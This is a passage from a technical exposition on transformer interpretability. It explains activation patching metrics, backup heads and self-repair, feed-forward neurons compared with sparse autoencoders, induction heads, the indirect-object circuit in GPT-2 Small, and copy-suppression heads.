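Here v is the inserted value, m is the midpoint of the two activations, and Δ is the partner's activation minus the normal one. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives λ = −4, far past the value for a false statement. Setting it to zero on the false statement gives λ = +4, which strengthens the original signal. Zeroing therefore pushes both statements towards "false" instead of neutralising the neuron. Inserting a mean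 near 4 would neutralise it, but for a pair with activations of 5 and 4.8, even a small deviation from the midpoint gives a large positive or negative λ.

The measured effect also depends on the metric. When Zhang and Nanda swapped subjects in GPT-2 XL, the FFN effects at the last subject token totaled 4.33 times those at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the correct answer. In one IOI experiment, the correct name had a probability of only 0.03 after corruption, so no component could lower it by more than that. Two heads were known to hurt the answer, and measuring probability revealed only one of them, while measuring the logit difference revealed both.

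Heimersheim and Nanda note that logit differences can also mislead. A corrupted model often strongly favors the wrong answer, so a patch that only damages the model lowers the wrong answer's logit and looks like a partial restoration. They recommend computing several metrics and checking the individual logits.

Published heatmaps often show the effect of patching several adjacent layers together. Zhang and Nanda compared the joint effect of restoring a window of FFNs with the sum of the effects of restoring each one separately. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peak of the joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the peak of the sum. Restoring single layers gave only a weak peak, at layer 15. The effect may require several of the layers, as in the two-component example, or restoring the whole window may stop corrupted information from re-entering between its layers. In either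 case, the result applies to the whole window, although the plot places it at the middle layer.

### Backup heads and the hydra effect

Removing an important component often hurts the prediction much less than the component's direct share suggests, even though the removal may also disrupt later components. Kevin Wang and colleagues, who mapped the heads behind the IOI task in 2022, found that when they removed the name movers in GPT-2 Small, other heads did more of the same job. They called these heads backup name movers.

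Gong and colleagues measured how much the eight backup heads compensate. In the intact model, the correct name's logit was 2.57 higher than the other name's. Removing all three name movers lowered this gap only to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held the backups at their original outputs, the gap shrank by a further 0.57. Removing both groups of heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, a positive interaction, as in the "either is enough" case.

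McGrath and colleagues found the same pattern on factual prompts in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer Google DeepMind model. On 1,209 CounterFact prompts, they replaced the output of each attention layer and each FFN in turn at the last position and recalculated the direct effects of all later layers. In one example, replacing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation the hydra effect. Some late FFNs that normally lower the logit of the model's top token lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the token was replaced.

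In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. After ablations in early layers, later attention did more of the compensating, but by layer 23 nearly all of the response came from FFNs. Wang's group had suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, caused the compensation. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, so something else must be able to produce the effect.

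McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to distinguish backup from erasure, either of which can produce an ablation score of zero. The model's output is x + f, where x comes from an early component and f from a later one. In erasure, f always equals −x, so the output is zero whether or not x is removed. In backup, f is zero when x is present and takes on x's original value when x is removed, so the output stays the same.

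### Self-repair of single heads

Entire layers are large things to remove, and factual prompts are a narrow test. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, resample-ablated individual heads of Pythia-1B, a small open model, on a million tokens of its training text. They defined

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

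Many heads showed self-repair, in which later components compensate for a head's removal, and so did heads in other model families. The repair was partial and very uneven. Even for the same head, later components might compensate for almost nothing on one token and overcompensate on the next, so that removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of that effect had no clear relation to how much removing them worsened the prediction.

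Self-repair appeared even in the last layer. Pythia runs attention and FFNs in parallel, so after a last-layer head there is no later head or FFN to compensate. That leaves the final normalisation, whose divisor changes when a head is gone, as in the Seattle and Paris example. It usually shrinks, because the head's output tends to point in a similar direction to the rest of the residual vector. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it,

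change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

In an invented example, a logit is 15, a head's direct effect on it is 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02. When the head is removed, the rescaling adds 0.3 to the logit and increases the head's lost contribution from 0.5 to 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% rescaling therefore offsets more than half of the head's contribution. On log-odds of 3 between two cities, the same rescaling would add back only 0.06, so this kind of self-repair matters much less when the metric is a logit difference.

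Ablating one head of the smaller Pythia-160M usually shrank the normalisation divisor on the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. It did so on 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate the contribution of normalisation at about 30%, but they describe this as a share of the head's direct effect in one place and as a share of self-repair in another.

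They traced another part of self-repair to individual FFN neurons that partly erase what a head writes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. A few neurons often accounted for much of this self-repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the top neuron made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases where that effect was largest. The neurons involved varied with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens.

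More speculatively, Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers each improve a running guess. In their account, if several heads can perform a function, the earliest one performs it and writes a signal that it has been performed. Without that signal, a later head performs it. They found heads that contributed less when their own output was added to their input in advance, which supports this idea. However, heads that perform some basic functions, such as looking up the previous token, did not seem to undergo self-repair, which is evidence against it.

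Partial self-repair is a modest problem for a search that only has to separate important heads from unimportant ones, because 30% of a large effect is still easy to see. It is more serious for a comparison between attention and FFNs. Many later components may compensate for the loss of a head in a middle layer, while only the normalisation comes after the last FFN, so ablation can make the head look less important than it is.

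### Backup or released opposition

Recent work disputes whether compensating components switch on after the damage or respond in the same way all along. Ahmad and colleagues argue for the second view. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carried over half of the true/false verdict. They then varied the activation of these neurons in steps and measured the contribution E of later neurons and head directions. A component that switches on in an emergency should stay flat and then jump. Instead, within the normal range of activations, most followed a straight line:

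E = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the varied neurons, and γ measures how strongly the component responds to them. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of those, so their support for the verdict rose steadily as the main signal weakened. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at doses in between fairly well. In the IOI circuit of GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the method could test followed the same linear relationship, all with negative slopes.

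A component can have a negative slope without having opposed the answer in the intact model. Gong and colleagues found that the eight backup heads together already added 0.57 before any component was removed. Ahmad and colleagues chose directions linked to words about truth and falsity, so their result of 52 out of 68 may not hold for components in general.

They attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation to normalisation, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. But the interventions differ, since removing a head usually shortens the residual vector, while moving a neuron towards its value on the opposite statement doesn't necessarily do so. Gong and colleagues froze the normalisation in GPT-2 Small and found that the backup heads kept about 80% of their added importance, so normalisation doesn't cause most of the compensation on this task either.

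*Conditional Co-Ablation* shows that methods examining only the intact model can miss backup heads, because a backup that does nothing until another component fails can look exactly like an irrelevant component. The best method that used only the intact model, a refined form of attribution patching, scored 0.665 at identifying the eight backups, where 0.5 is chance. Measuring how much each head's ablation effect grew after the name movers were removed scored 0.941. A gradient score that made the same before-and-after comparison reached 0.938, so the comparison mattered more than the choice between gradients and ablation.

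*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) points to two separate processes in Pythia-410M. As ten heads that retrieve information from the context were removed one by one, backup heads compensated more, and heads that normally suppress copied tokens gradually stopped doing so. The next experiment kept the retrieval heads but removed their direct contribution from the inputs of selected later heads. Suppression weakened again, but the backup heads did not compensate. The suppressing heads' response can therefore be explained by their having less retrieval output to oppose, while the backup heads must respond to something that reaches them less directly.

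Components also often oppose each other when nothing has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The outputs of adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. FFNs did most of the reversing. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the output, the next layer often wrote in the direction of what was missing, which looks like self-repair. But GPT-2 showed no such reversal between adjacent layers, even though researchers first saw backup heads in GPT-2 Small.

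## What feed-forward layers detect and write

Ablating an FFN shows whether a prediction depends on it, but not what the layer responded to or what it wrote. To find that out, researchers look at the layer's individual neurons.

### The output as a sum over neurons

Let x be the vector that an FFN receives at one position, and let kᵢ and vᵢ be the FFN key and FFN value of neuron i. Leaving out constant bias terms, the output of a layer with N neurons is

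m = n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + … + n_N v_N, where nᵢ = σ(x · kᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the activation of neuron i.

Geva and colleagues compared FFNs to earlier networks with an explicit memory, which match an input against stored keys and retrieve a weighted average of stored values. Those networks pass the matches through a softmax, so a strong match with one key reduces the weight of all the others. Keys in an FFN don't compete in this way, and hundreds of neurons can be active at once. The key-value description is still standard. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) defines a neuron as a key weight paired with a value weight, and *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses the same formula to study arithmetic.

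In a gated FFN, each neuron has a second input vector, the gate vector gᵢ:

nᵢ = (x · kᵢ) × SiLU(x · gᵢ)

SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to almost zero. If x · gᵢ is 3 and x · kᵢ is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If x · kᵢ is −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts its FFN value from the residual stream. So the same gated neuron can raise the scores of a group of tokens on one input and lower them on another.

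When the gate is strongly positive, the activation is close to the plain product of the two dot products, which equals

¼ [(x · (kᵢ + gᵢ))² − (x · (kᵢ − gᵢ))²]

A gated neuron's large positive activations come from inputs that line up with the sum of its two input vectors, and its large negative activations come from inputs that line up with their difference. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) therefore counts each gated neuron as two units, one for each sign.

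### Which texts activate a neuron

Geva and colleagues studied an ungated 16-layer model trained on WikiText-103, a collection of over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. They sampled 160 neurons, 10 from each layer, and computed each neuron's activation at every position of every training sentence. For each neuron, they kept the 25 sentence beginnings, or prefixes, that activated it most. Graduate students in language processing then described every pattern that occurred in at least three of the 25 prefixes. They labelled a pattern "shallow" if it was something like a repeated word, and "semantic" if it was a shared topic.

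The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. These patterns covered 65–80% of the prefixes. One neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", one in layer 6 to military text ending in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 to descriptions of television shows. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9 and semantic ones in layers 10 to 16.

A second test didn't rely on human labels. For another 1,600 neurons, the researchers took the prefixes that activated each neuron most strongly, deleted the first, the last or a random token, and recomputed the activation. Deleting the last token changed the activation most, but the effect was smaller in the upper layers, as expected if neurons there respond more to topics than to particular words. For a neuron to respond to a topic, attention must already have brought information about it to the neuron's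 position.

### Which tokens a neuron favours

To interpret the FFN values, Geva and colleagues multiplied each one by the unembedding, as the logit lens does with the residual stream, and compared the top-scoring token with the word that followed the neuron's strongest prefix. For one neuron in layer 15, an ideal case, the top-scoring token is "part", which also followed 92% of the neuron's 50 strongest prefixes, including one that ended in "owing in large".

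Few neurons show such a clear match. In layers 1 to 10, the top token almost never matched the next word. In later layers, the match rate rose to as much as 3.5%, or about 140 of a layer's 4,096 neurons. A token picked at random from the vocabulary of about 270,000 would match 0.0004% of the time, but this is a weak baseline because always guessing a common word such as "the" would do far better. The low rate in the early layers may be partly because the logit lens works poorly there.

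A single neuron rarely determines which token a layer favours. On 4,000 prefixes that the model had not seen in training, 10% to 50% of a layer's neurons were active. In every layer, the top token of the FFN's output matched none of its neurons' top tokens in at least about 68% of cases. When a neuron's top token matched the layer's, the token was a common word such as "of" in 60% of cases, and the prefix had fewer than five tokens in 43%. Geva and colleagues suggest that individual neurons may store very common continuations, while other predictions require a combination of neurons.

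The top token in the feed-forward layer's output also rarely became the top token of the residual stream. Adding the layer's output usually left the stream's top token unchanged. When the top token did change, the new one was mostly a third token that scored fairly well in both the stream and the layer's output.

These experiments are good evidence that strong activations follow recognisable patterns, and some evidence that upper-layer neurons favour suitable continuations. They are weaker evidence that a neuron has one meaning, because 25 prefixes are a tiny sample, taken only from its strongest activations. One person labelled each neuron, and nobody labelled random directions for comparison. The results also don't show that FFNs store facts, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. "Memory" here means only that a pattern in the input triggers a fixed output, and "owing in large" followed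 by "part" is a phrase, not a fact about the world. Geva and colleagues also didn't change any neurons to test whether the prediction changed, but later work on "knowledge neurons" and rank-one editing did.

### Raising groups of related tokens

Even if an FFN value rarely singles out the right next token, it may favour a useful group of tokens. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* by looking at the top 30 tokens of each FFN value instead of only the first.

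Ignoring normalisation, a neuron with activation nᵢ and output vector vᵢ adds nᵢ(u · vᵢ) to the logit of a token with unembedding column u. The product u · vᵢ ranks the tokens in the same order for every text, and the activation determines how much the neuron changes their logits.

For example, an activation of 2 and a product of 0.5 raise the token's logit by 1, which multiplies its odds relative to an unaffected token by about 2.7.

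The researchers sampled 10 neurons per layer from the same 16-layer model and from the smallest GPT-2. Annotators looked for patterns shared by at least four of each neuron's top 30 tokens. In GPT-2, one neuron's list included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers" and "sushi", and another's included "kg", "percent", "yards" and "pounds". The annotators also labelled random vectors with matching statistics and complete FFN outputs. The table gives the share of top tokens that fitted some pattern, excluding groups of punctuation and very common words.

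| Vectors | 16-layer model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| FFN values of single neurons | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Complete FFN outputs | 19.7% | 11.8% |

Annotators found patterns in single neurons much more often than in random vectors. But the rate for random vectors was still over 40% of the rate for real neurons, so some of the patterns in real neurons may also be accidental. Complete FFN outputs scored lowest, even though they are what the model adds to the residual stream; a sum of hundreds of interpretable vectors is not necessarily interpretable.

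Geva and colleagues also investigated whether FFNs choose a token by raising it or by lowering its competitors. They read the residual stream through the unembedding before and after each FFN and picked out two kinds of change. In one, the model's eventual answer moved into first place and stayed there. In the other, the token in first place fell behind. For each change, they took the 10 neurons with the largest outputs and recorded how much each added to the token's logit. These are the averages for a 24-layer GPT-2:

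| Token | Largest addition | Mean | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves into first place and stays | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| Falls from first place | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |

A few neurons strongly promoted the tokens that moved up. Neurons promoted the tokens that fell about as much as they suppressed them, which suggests that these tokens fell mainly because others overtook them. The evidence from the 16-layer model is weaker, because the mean was close to zero for both groups and only the largest additions fit this pattern, at 1.2 for tokens that moved up and 0.5 for tokens that fell.

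The last few layers are an exception, because some neurons there strongly lower the leading token's score. McGrath and colleagues later found the same behaviour in the late FFNs of Chinchilla 7B. In GPT-2, only 1.7% of neurons produced the most extreme increases and decreases in token scores. Some of these neurons promoted rare tokens and others very common ones.

In the study's one intervention, the researchers read lists of top tokens to choose 10 GPT-2 neurons that favoured words such as "safe" and "thank", then fixed their activations at 3. On prompts selected to provoke offensive text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. A set of 10 neurons chosen with an automatic toxicity score lowered it only to 52.7%. Fixing the manually chosen neurons also made the model predict text less well, raising its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) from 21.7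 to 25.3. The experiment confirms that writing these neurons' vectors has roughly the effect that their top tokens suggest. But the neurons were held at an unusually high activation, so the experiment doesn't show what they do in normal use.

### Neurons with several meanings

An average of 3.6 patterns per neuron suggests that a single neuron does not represent a single concept. Some of those patterns are related, such as text ending in "press" and text about the news. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. For example, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that when Gemma 3 4B has to translate the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 respond, all of them polysemantic.

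The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer spreads each concept over several neurons. A layer with 4,096 neurons could represent at most 4,096 concepts if each had its own neuron, but it has about 8.4 million pairs of neurons, so it can represent far more concepts by using combinations. Concepts that share a neuron interfere with each other because each of them activates it, but this causes few problems if they rarely occur together.

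Superposition makes it risky to label a neuron by the inputs that activate it most. A neuron that responds most to television shows may also respond moderately to many other topics, and these moderate activations can add up to a large part of the layer's output.

### Neurons compared with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a common response to this problem. An SAE is a separate network that researchers train to rebuild a model's internal vector x from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

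f = ReLU(x W_enc + b_enc), x ≈ f W_dec + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and training pushes most entries of f to zero as well. Each entry is called a feature, and ideally it corresponds to one concept. The formula has the same form as an FFN, because in both, how well the input matches determines the strength of an output vector. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) therefore gave FFN neurons the same tests as SAE features.

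They used SAEBench, a set of automatic tests for SAEs, on five models. The table shows some results for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B. One version keeps only the 10 strongest neurons at each position. The last column shows results for a model with random weights.

| Test | SAE | All neurons | Top 10 neurons | Random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting activations from a description | 0.782 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
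| Detecting a concept with a few units | 0.846 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Splitting one concept over several units (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Removing a misleading cue | 0.170 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |
| Share of variation reproduced | 0.699 | 1.000 | 0.160 | 1.000 |

In the description test, a language model summarises what activates a unit and then predicts which of 14 new texts will activate it. SAE features scored somewhat higher than neurons, but neurons scored nearly as well when only the strongest were kept. SAEs had a clearer advantage in removing a misleading cue, such as gender when the task is to identify a profession. Ye and colleagues give this test little weight because its results vary greatly with the settings. Neurons reproduce the layer's output perfectly because they are the layer's own units, whereas the SAE misses about 30% of the variation.

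In the description test, trained neurons scored only 0.031 higher than neurons with random weights, and the SAE only 0.103 higher. Only two of the 14 texts activate the unit, so answering "inactive" every time would score 0.857, more than any method in the table. The test can rank methods, but a score of 0.78 does not mean researchers understand 78% of a feature.

A manual check gave similar results. One of the researchers inspected 50 units from each method, with 10 texts per unit, without knowing which method each unit came from. The researcher saw no clear pattern in 36 of the neurons and 35 of the SAE features. Only 8 neurons and 9 SAE features seemed to respond to a concept rather than a surface detail. Geva's annotators found a pattern in every neuron, but the models were different, and the annotators could count any pattern that three of 25 texts shared. With one annotator and 50 units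 per method, the manual check could easily miss a moderate difference between the methods. Ye and colleagues therefore show that SAEs have a smaller advantage than many researchers assumed, but not that neurons are easy to interpret.

Neurons look better when the test is whether a small set of them can account for the model's behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B choose between singular and plural verbs. They kept the normal activations of about 200 neurons (counting a neuron separately at each position) and replaced all the others with averages. The model's preference for the correct verb remained almost intact. When the researchers ranked neurons using integrated gradients, they needed somewhat more neurons than SAE features, but with a different gradient method they needed about the same number.

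Some single neurons also had clear effects. On 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Arora and colleagues rescaled one neuron in layer 23 that responds to phrases about state capitals. This alone changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. But the full set for the Dallas question had 257 neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions by hand. They acknowledge that such sets are still too large for a person to interpret easily.

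How clear a neuron looks also depends on which activations one examines. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which learn to imitate an FFN using sparser units. An automatic test of whether a unit's examples belong together gave the two similar scores when it used only the strongest activations. When it used the whole range of activations, the neurons' scores fell noticeably more than the transcoder features' scores. Geva examined the 25 prefixes that activated each neuron most strongly, which fall in the range where neurons look clearest.

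Neurons were also poor at detecting very specific patterns. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases and found the neuron and the transcoder feature that best detected each one. The text that most activated the transcoder feature contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost no cases for neurons. In a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20.1%.

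### FFNs that work as lookup tables

All these studies try to interpret FFNs that nobody designed to be interpretable. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, instead changed the architecture. In a standard model, the FFN's input is hard to describe because it mixes the current token with everything that attention has added. In MemoryLLM, every FFN receives only the normalised embedding of the current token:

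x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + FFN(x(0))

Attention still works on the full residual stream. Since the FFN's input now depends only on the token, its output does too, and one can compute it in advance for every token in the vocabulary and store the results in tables. For the largest model, with 24 layers, a width of 2,048 and 128,256 tokens, these tables take up 12.6 GB. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 reduces this to 3.15 GB and hardly changes perplexity.

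Geva's group had to use sampled text to study which inputs activate which neurons, but the tables show this directly. Jaiswal and colleagues grouped tokens by their neuron activations in the first layer and found clusters of punctuation marks, personal names and places. Similar tokens therefore tend to activate similar neurons. This is perhaps not very surprising, since similar tokens often already have similar embeddings.

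To see what the tables contribute, the researchers halved all FFN outputs. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, fell from 51.6% to 31.7%. On PIQA, which tests practical reasoning about everyday objects, it fell only from 70.2% to 68.0%. They conclude that FFNs matter more for recall than for reasoning. Some of their other tests fit this conclusion less well. Winogrande, a reasoning task, offers two answers, and the intact model got only 52.3% right, so its score was already close to the 50% expected from guessing and had almost no room to fall. LAMBADA, which they count as recall, asks for the last word of a passage and is designed to require the wider context.

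The design makes the model worse for its size. After training on 50 billion tokens, the models had these perplexities:

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters outside the tables | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 737 million | 737 million | 19.73 | 25.49 |
| MemoryLLM | 737 million | 245 million | 22.08 | 29.98 |
| MemoryLLM | 1,208 million | 402 million | 20.93 | 27.26 |
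| Standard | 265 million | 265 million | 23.19 | 32.22 |

At the same total size, MemoryLLM's perplexity is 12% higher than the standard model's on web text and 18% higher on Wikipedia. Even the version with 1.2 billion parameters does worse than the standard model with 737 million. MemoryLLM compares well only if the parameter count excludes its tables, which can stay in ordinary storage until the model uses them. A variant, Flex-MemoryLLM, moves some FFN parameters into a linear layer that works on the residual stream. With about 1.2 billion parameters in total, 704 million of them outside the tables, it comes close to the standard model.

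MemoryLLM shows that a model can make good use of FFNs that receive only the current token as input, but it does not show that the FFNs of standard models work this way. In "The Space Needle is in the city of", a standard FFN at "Needle" can respond to the whole name, because attention has already added information from "Space". MemoryLLM's entry for "Needle" is the same in every text, whether or not the word refers to the building, so attention has to do more to connect the building to Seattle.

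## What attention heads read, move and suppress

An attention head selects which positions to read from and transforms the information it takes from them. These two functions are separable, so researchers can examine each directly in the head's weights.

### The two circuits of a head

Let x_i be the normalised residual vector at the current position and x_j the one at an earlier position. Elhage and colleagues group a head's four matrices into two products:

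score of position j = x_i (W_Q W_Kᵀ) x_jᵀ / √k

output at position i = α₁x₁ (W_V W_O) + … + α_i x_i (W_V W_O)

Here k is the length of the head's queries and keys, and α_j is the attention weight on position j. The product W_Q W_Kᵀ is the query-key (QK) circuit, and the product W_V W_O is the output-value (OV) circuit. Once the attention weights are fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the vectors.

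Combining the OV circuit with the embedding matrix before it and the unembedding matrix after it gives a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, or 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000. Each entry is the amount by which attending to one token raises the logit of another. In a head that copies, the largest entries are on the diagonal, where each token raises its own logit. In a one-layer model without FFNs, Elhage and colleagues classified 10 of the 12 heads as copying heads, using a summary statistic that they consider imperfect.

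The large entries can also lie off the diagonal. In the same kind of model, a head attends from "K" to an earlier "Israel", and its OV circuit maps "Israel" to "nes". This makes "nes" more likely after "K", as in "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. The model has no FFNs, so its attention weights must hold this learned association.

However, a single head is limited in which associations it can store, because its attention weight depends on the current token and the source token, while what it writes depends only on the source token. A head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Similarly, a head that maps the Space Needle to both "Seattle" and "1962", the year it opened, would raise both answers whether the prompt asks for the city or the year. Another component would have to choose between them. An FFN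 at the last position could do this, because its neurons can respond to a combination of subject and relation.

Heads can also write something close to the opposite of what they attend to. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer to solve Sudoku puzzles. Many heads in its middle layers attend to a single row, column or box, or to a group of three. They lower the logits of digits already present there and raise those of the missing digits.

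### Induction heads on a repeated sequence

The best-known example of heads working together is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has appeared before. Take the text "red lamp seven red", with one token per word. A model with induction heads will favour "lamp" as the next token, as follows:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at position 2 attends to position 1. It adds information to the vector at "lamp" that the preceding token was "red".
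2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the current token, "red" at position 4. Its key matrix picks up the information about preceding tokens, so the key at position 2 also represents "red", and the two match.
3. The head attends to position 2, and its OV circuit copies "lamp" to the output.

If position 2 scores 4 and the other three positions score 0, "lamp" gets about 95% of the attention. The mechanism needs two layers because the vector at position 2 would contain no information about "red" without the previous-token head. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads also continue repeated sequences of random tokens, so the mechanism doesn't depend on meaningful text or memorised phrases.

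The usual test for these heads also uses random sequences. Researchers repeat a sequence and measure the average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top scores between 0.869 and 0.978 in eight small models, compared with about 0.011 for a random head.

A high score shows where a head attends, but the model may not depend on that head. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) mean-ablated the five strongest induction heads in several models. The loss ranged from 3.6% of the measured capability in GPT-2 Large to 63.7% in the most affected model, so other heads can often do the same job. The FFNs also contribute to copying. In Pythia-70M, *Reading Without a Reader* found that zeroing the top induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, while zeroing the FFN in the same layer lowered it by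 2.16, although removing an entire FFN is a much larger change than removing one head.

### How GPT-2 Small finds the indirect object

Heads can also pass along the location of a word instead of the word itself. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022) found this in GPT-2 Small when they traced how it does the indirect object task. In this task, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

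Working backwards from the output with path patching, they found a circuit of 26 heads. These are its main groups, leaving aside the backup heads:

| Heads | Position | Attend mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | Word after the first "John" | First "John" | Record which name came before |
| Duplicate-token | Second "John" | First "John" | Signal that the name is repeated, and where |
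| Induction | Second "John" | Word after the first "John" | Same signal, by another route |
| S-inhibition | "to" | Second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | "to" | "Mary" | Raise "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | "to" | "Mary" | Lower "Mary" |

(The S stands for the subject of the second clause, "John".)

To test whether name movers copy names in general, the researchers passed the vectors of many names through the heads' OV circuits. The input name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases for each of the three name movers, compared with under 20% for an average head. For the negative name movers, the rate was 98% when the researchers reversed the sign of the output.

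The S-inhibition heads could steer attention away from "John" by passing along either the name or its position. Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by replacing these heads' outputs with the outputs the same heads produced on sentences where the names, their order or both had changed. The table gives the resulting logit difference between the right name and the repeated one.

| Signal about the name | Original position | Reversed position |
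|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Names swapped | 1.77 | −3.16 |

These values roughly fit 2.31P + 0.99T, where P is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and T is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. The position appears to be relative, because adding words to the start of the sentence hardly changed the result.

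When every head outside the circuit was mean-ablated, the remaining heads kept 87% of the logit difference. But a search for weak points found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, with a gap of up to 3.09 in the logit difference. The circuit must therefore be missing heads that the model can use.

The task also requires FFNs, which the researchers left in place while studying the attention heads. The model still performed well when they removed any single FFN after the first, but it could not do the task when they removed every FFN after the first. The experiments show how attention selects the name, but not that attention can do the task alone.

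The circuit suggested a way to make the model fail. Since the model relies on detecting a repeated name, the researchers added a sentence that repeated the other name, such as a remark that Mary had enjoyed her day. GPT-2 Small then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead.

### A head that suppresses copying

Negative name movers seem odd because they make the right answer less likely. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains one of them by examining it on ordinary web text. The head is L10H7, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, counting both from 0.

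Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components may predict "love" because the word has just appeared. L10H7 attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct continuation, "war", more likely. The head suppresses words that appear in the context and are already likely predictions. In the indirect object task, "Mary" meets both conditions, so the head lowers its logit even though it is the correct answer. On the training text as a whole, suppression improves the model's predictions.

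The head's weights fit this description. McDougall and colleagues formed a query from the direction that predicts a given token and keys from the tokens themselves. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the predicted token's own key scored highest. They then computed the head's output when it attends to only one token. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell the most.

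They next restricted the head to this behaviour. It could take specific information only from the 5% of context tokens that the model already considered most likely to come next, and it could only lower the logits of those tokens. To score the restricted head, they used

effect explained = 1 − D_restricted / D_removed

where D is the average KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities move from their normal values. The restricted head explained 76.9% of L10H7's direct effect. The remainder may involve other functions, and the account does not predict exactly how strongly the head will suppress a word in a given text. Still, it covers a whole range of ordinary text, while the indirect object circuit covers a few sentence templates.

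### Heads that carry a task

Given the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model can answer "Cairo" by learning the task from the examples, which is called few-shot learning. Copying can't explain this answer, because "Cairo" isn't in the prompt. Some heads encode the task in a function vector, which makes the model perform the task even on a prompt without examples.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared these function vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. To identify function vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the prompt's examples, so that "Greece" might be paired with "Beijing". They then replaced one head's output with its average over prompts with correct examples and measured how much this restored the right answer.

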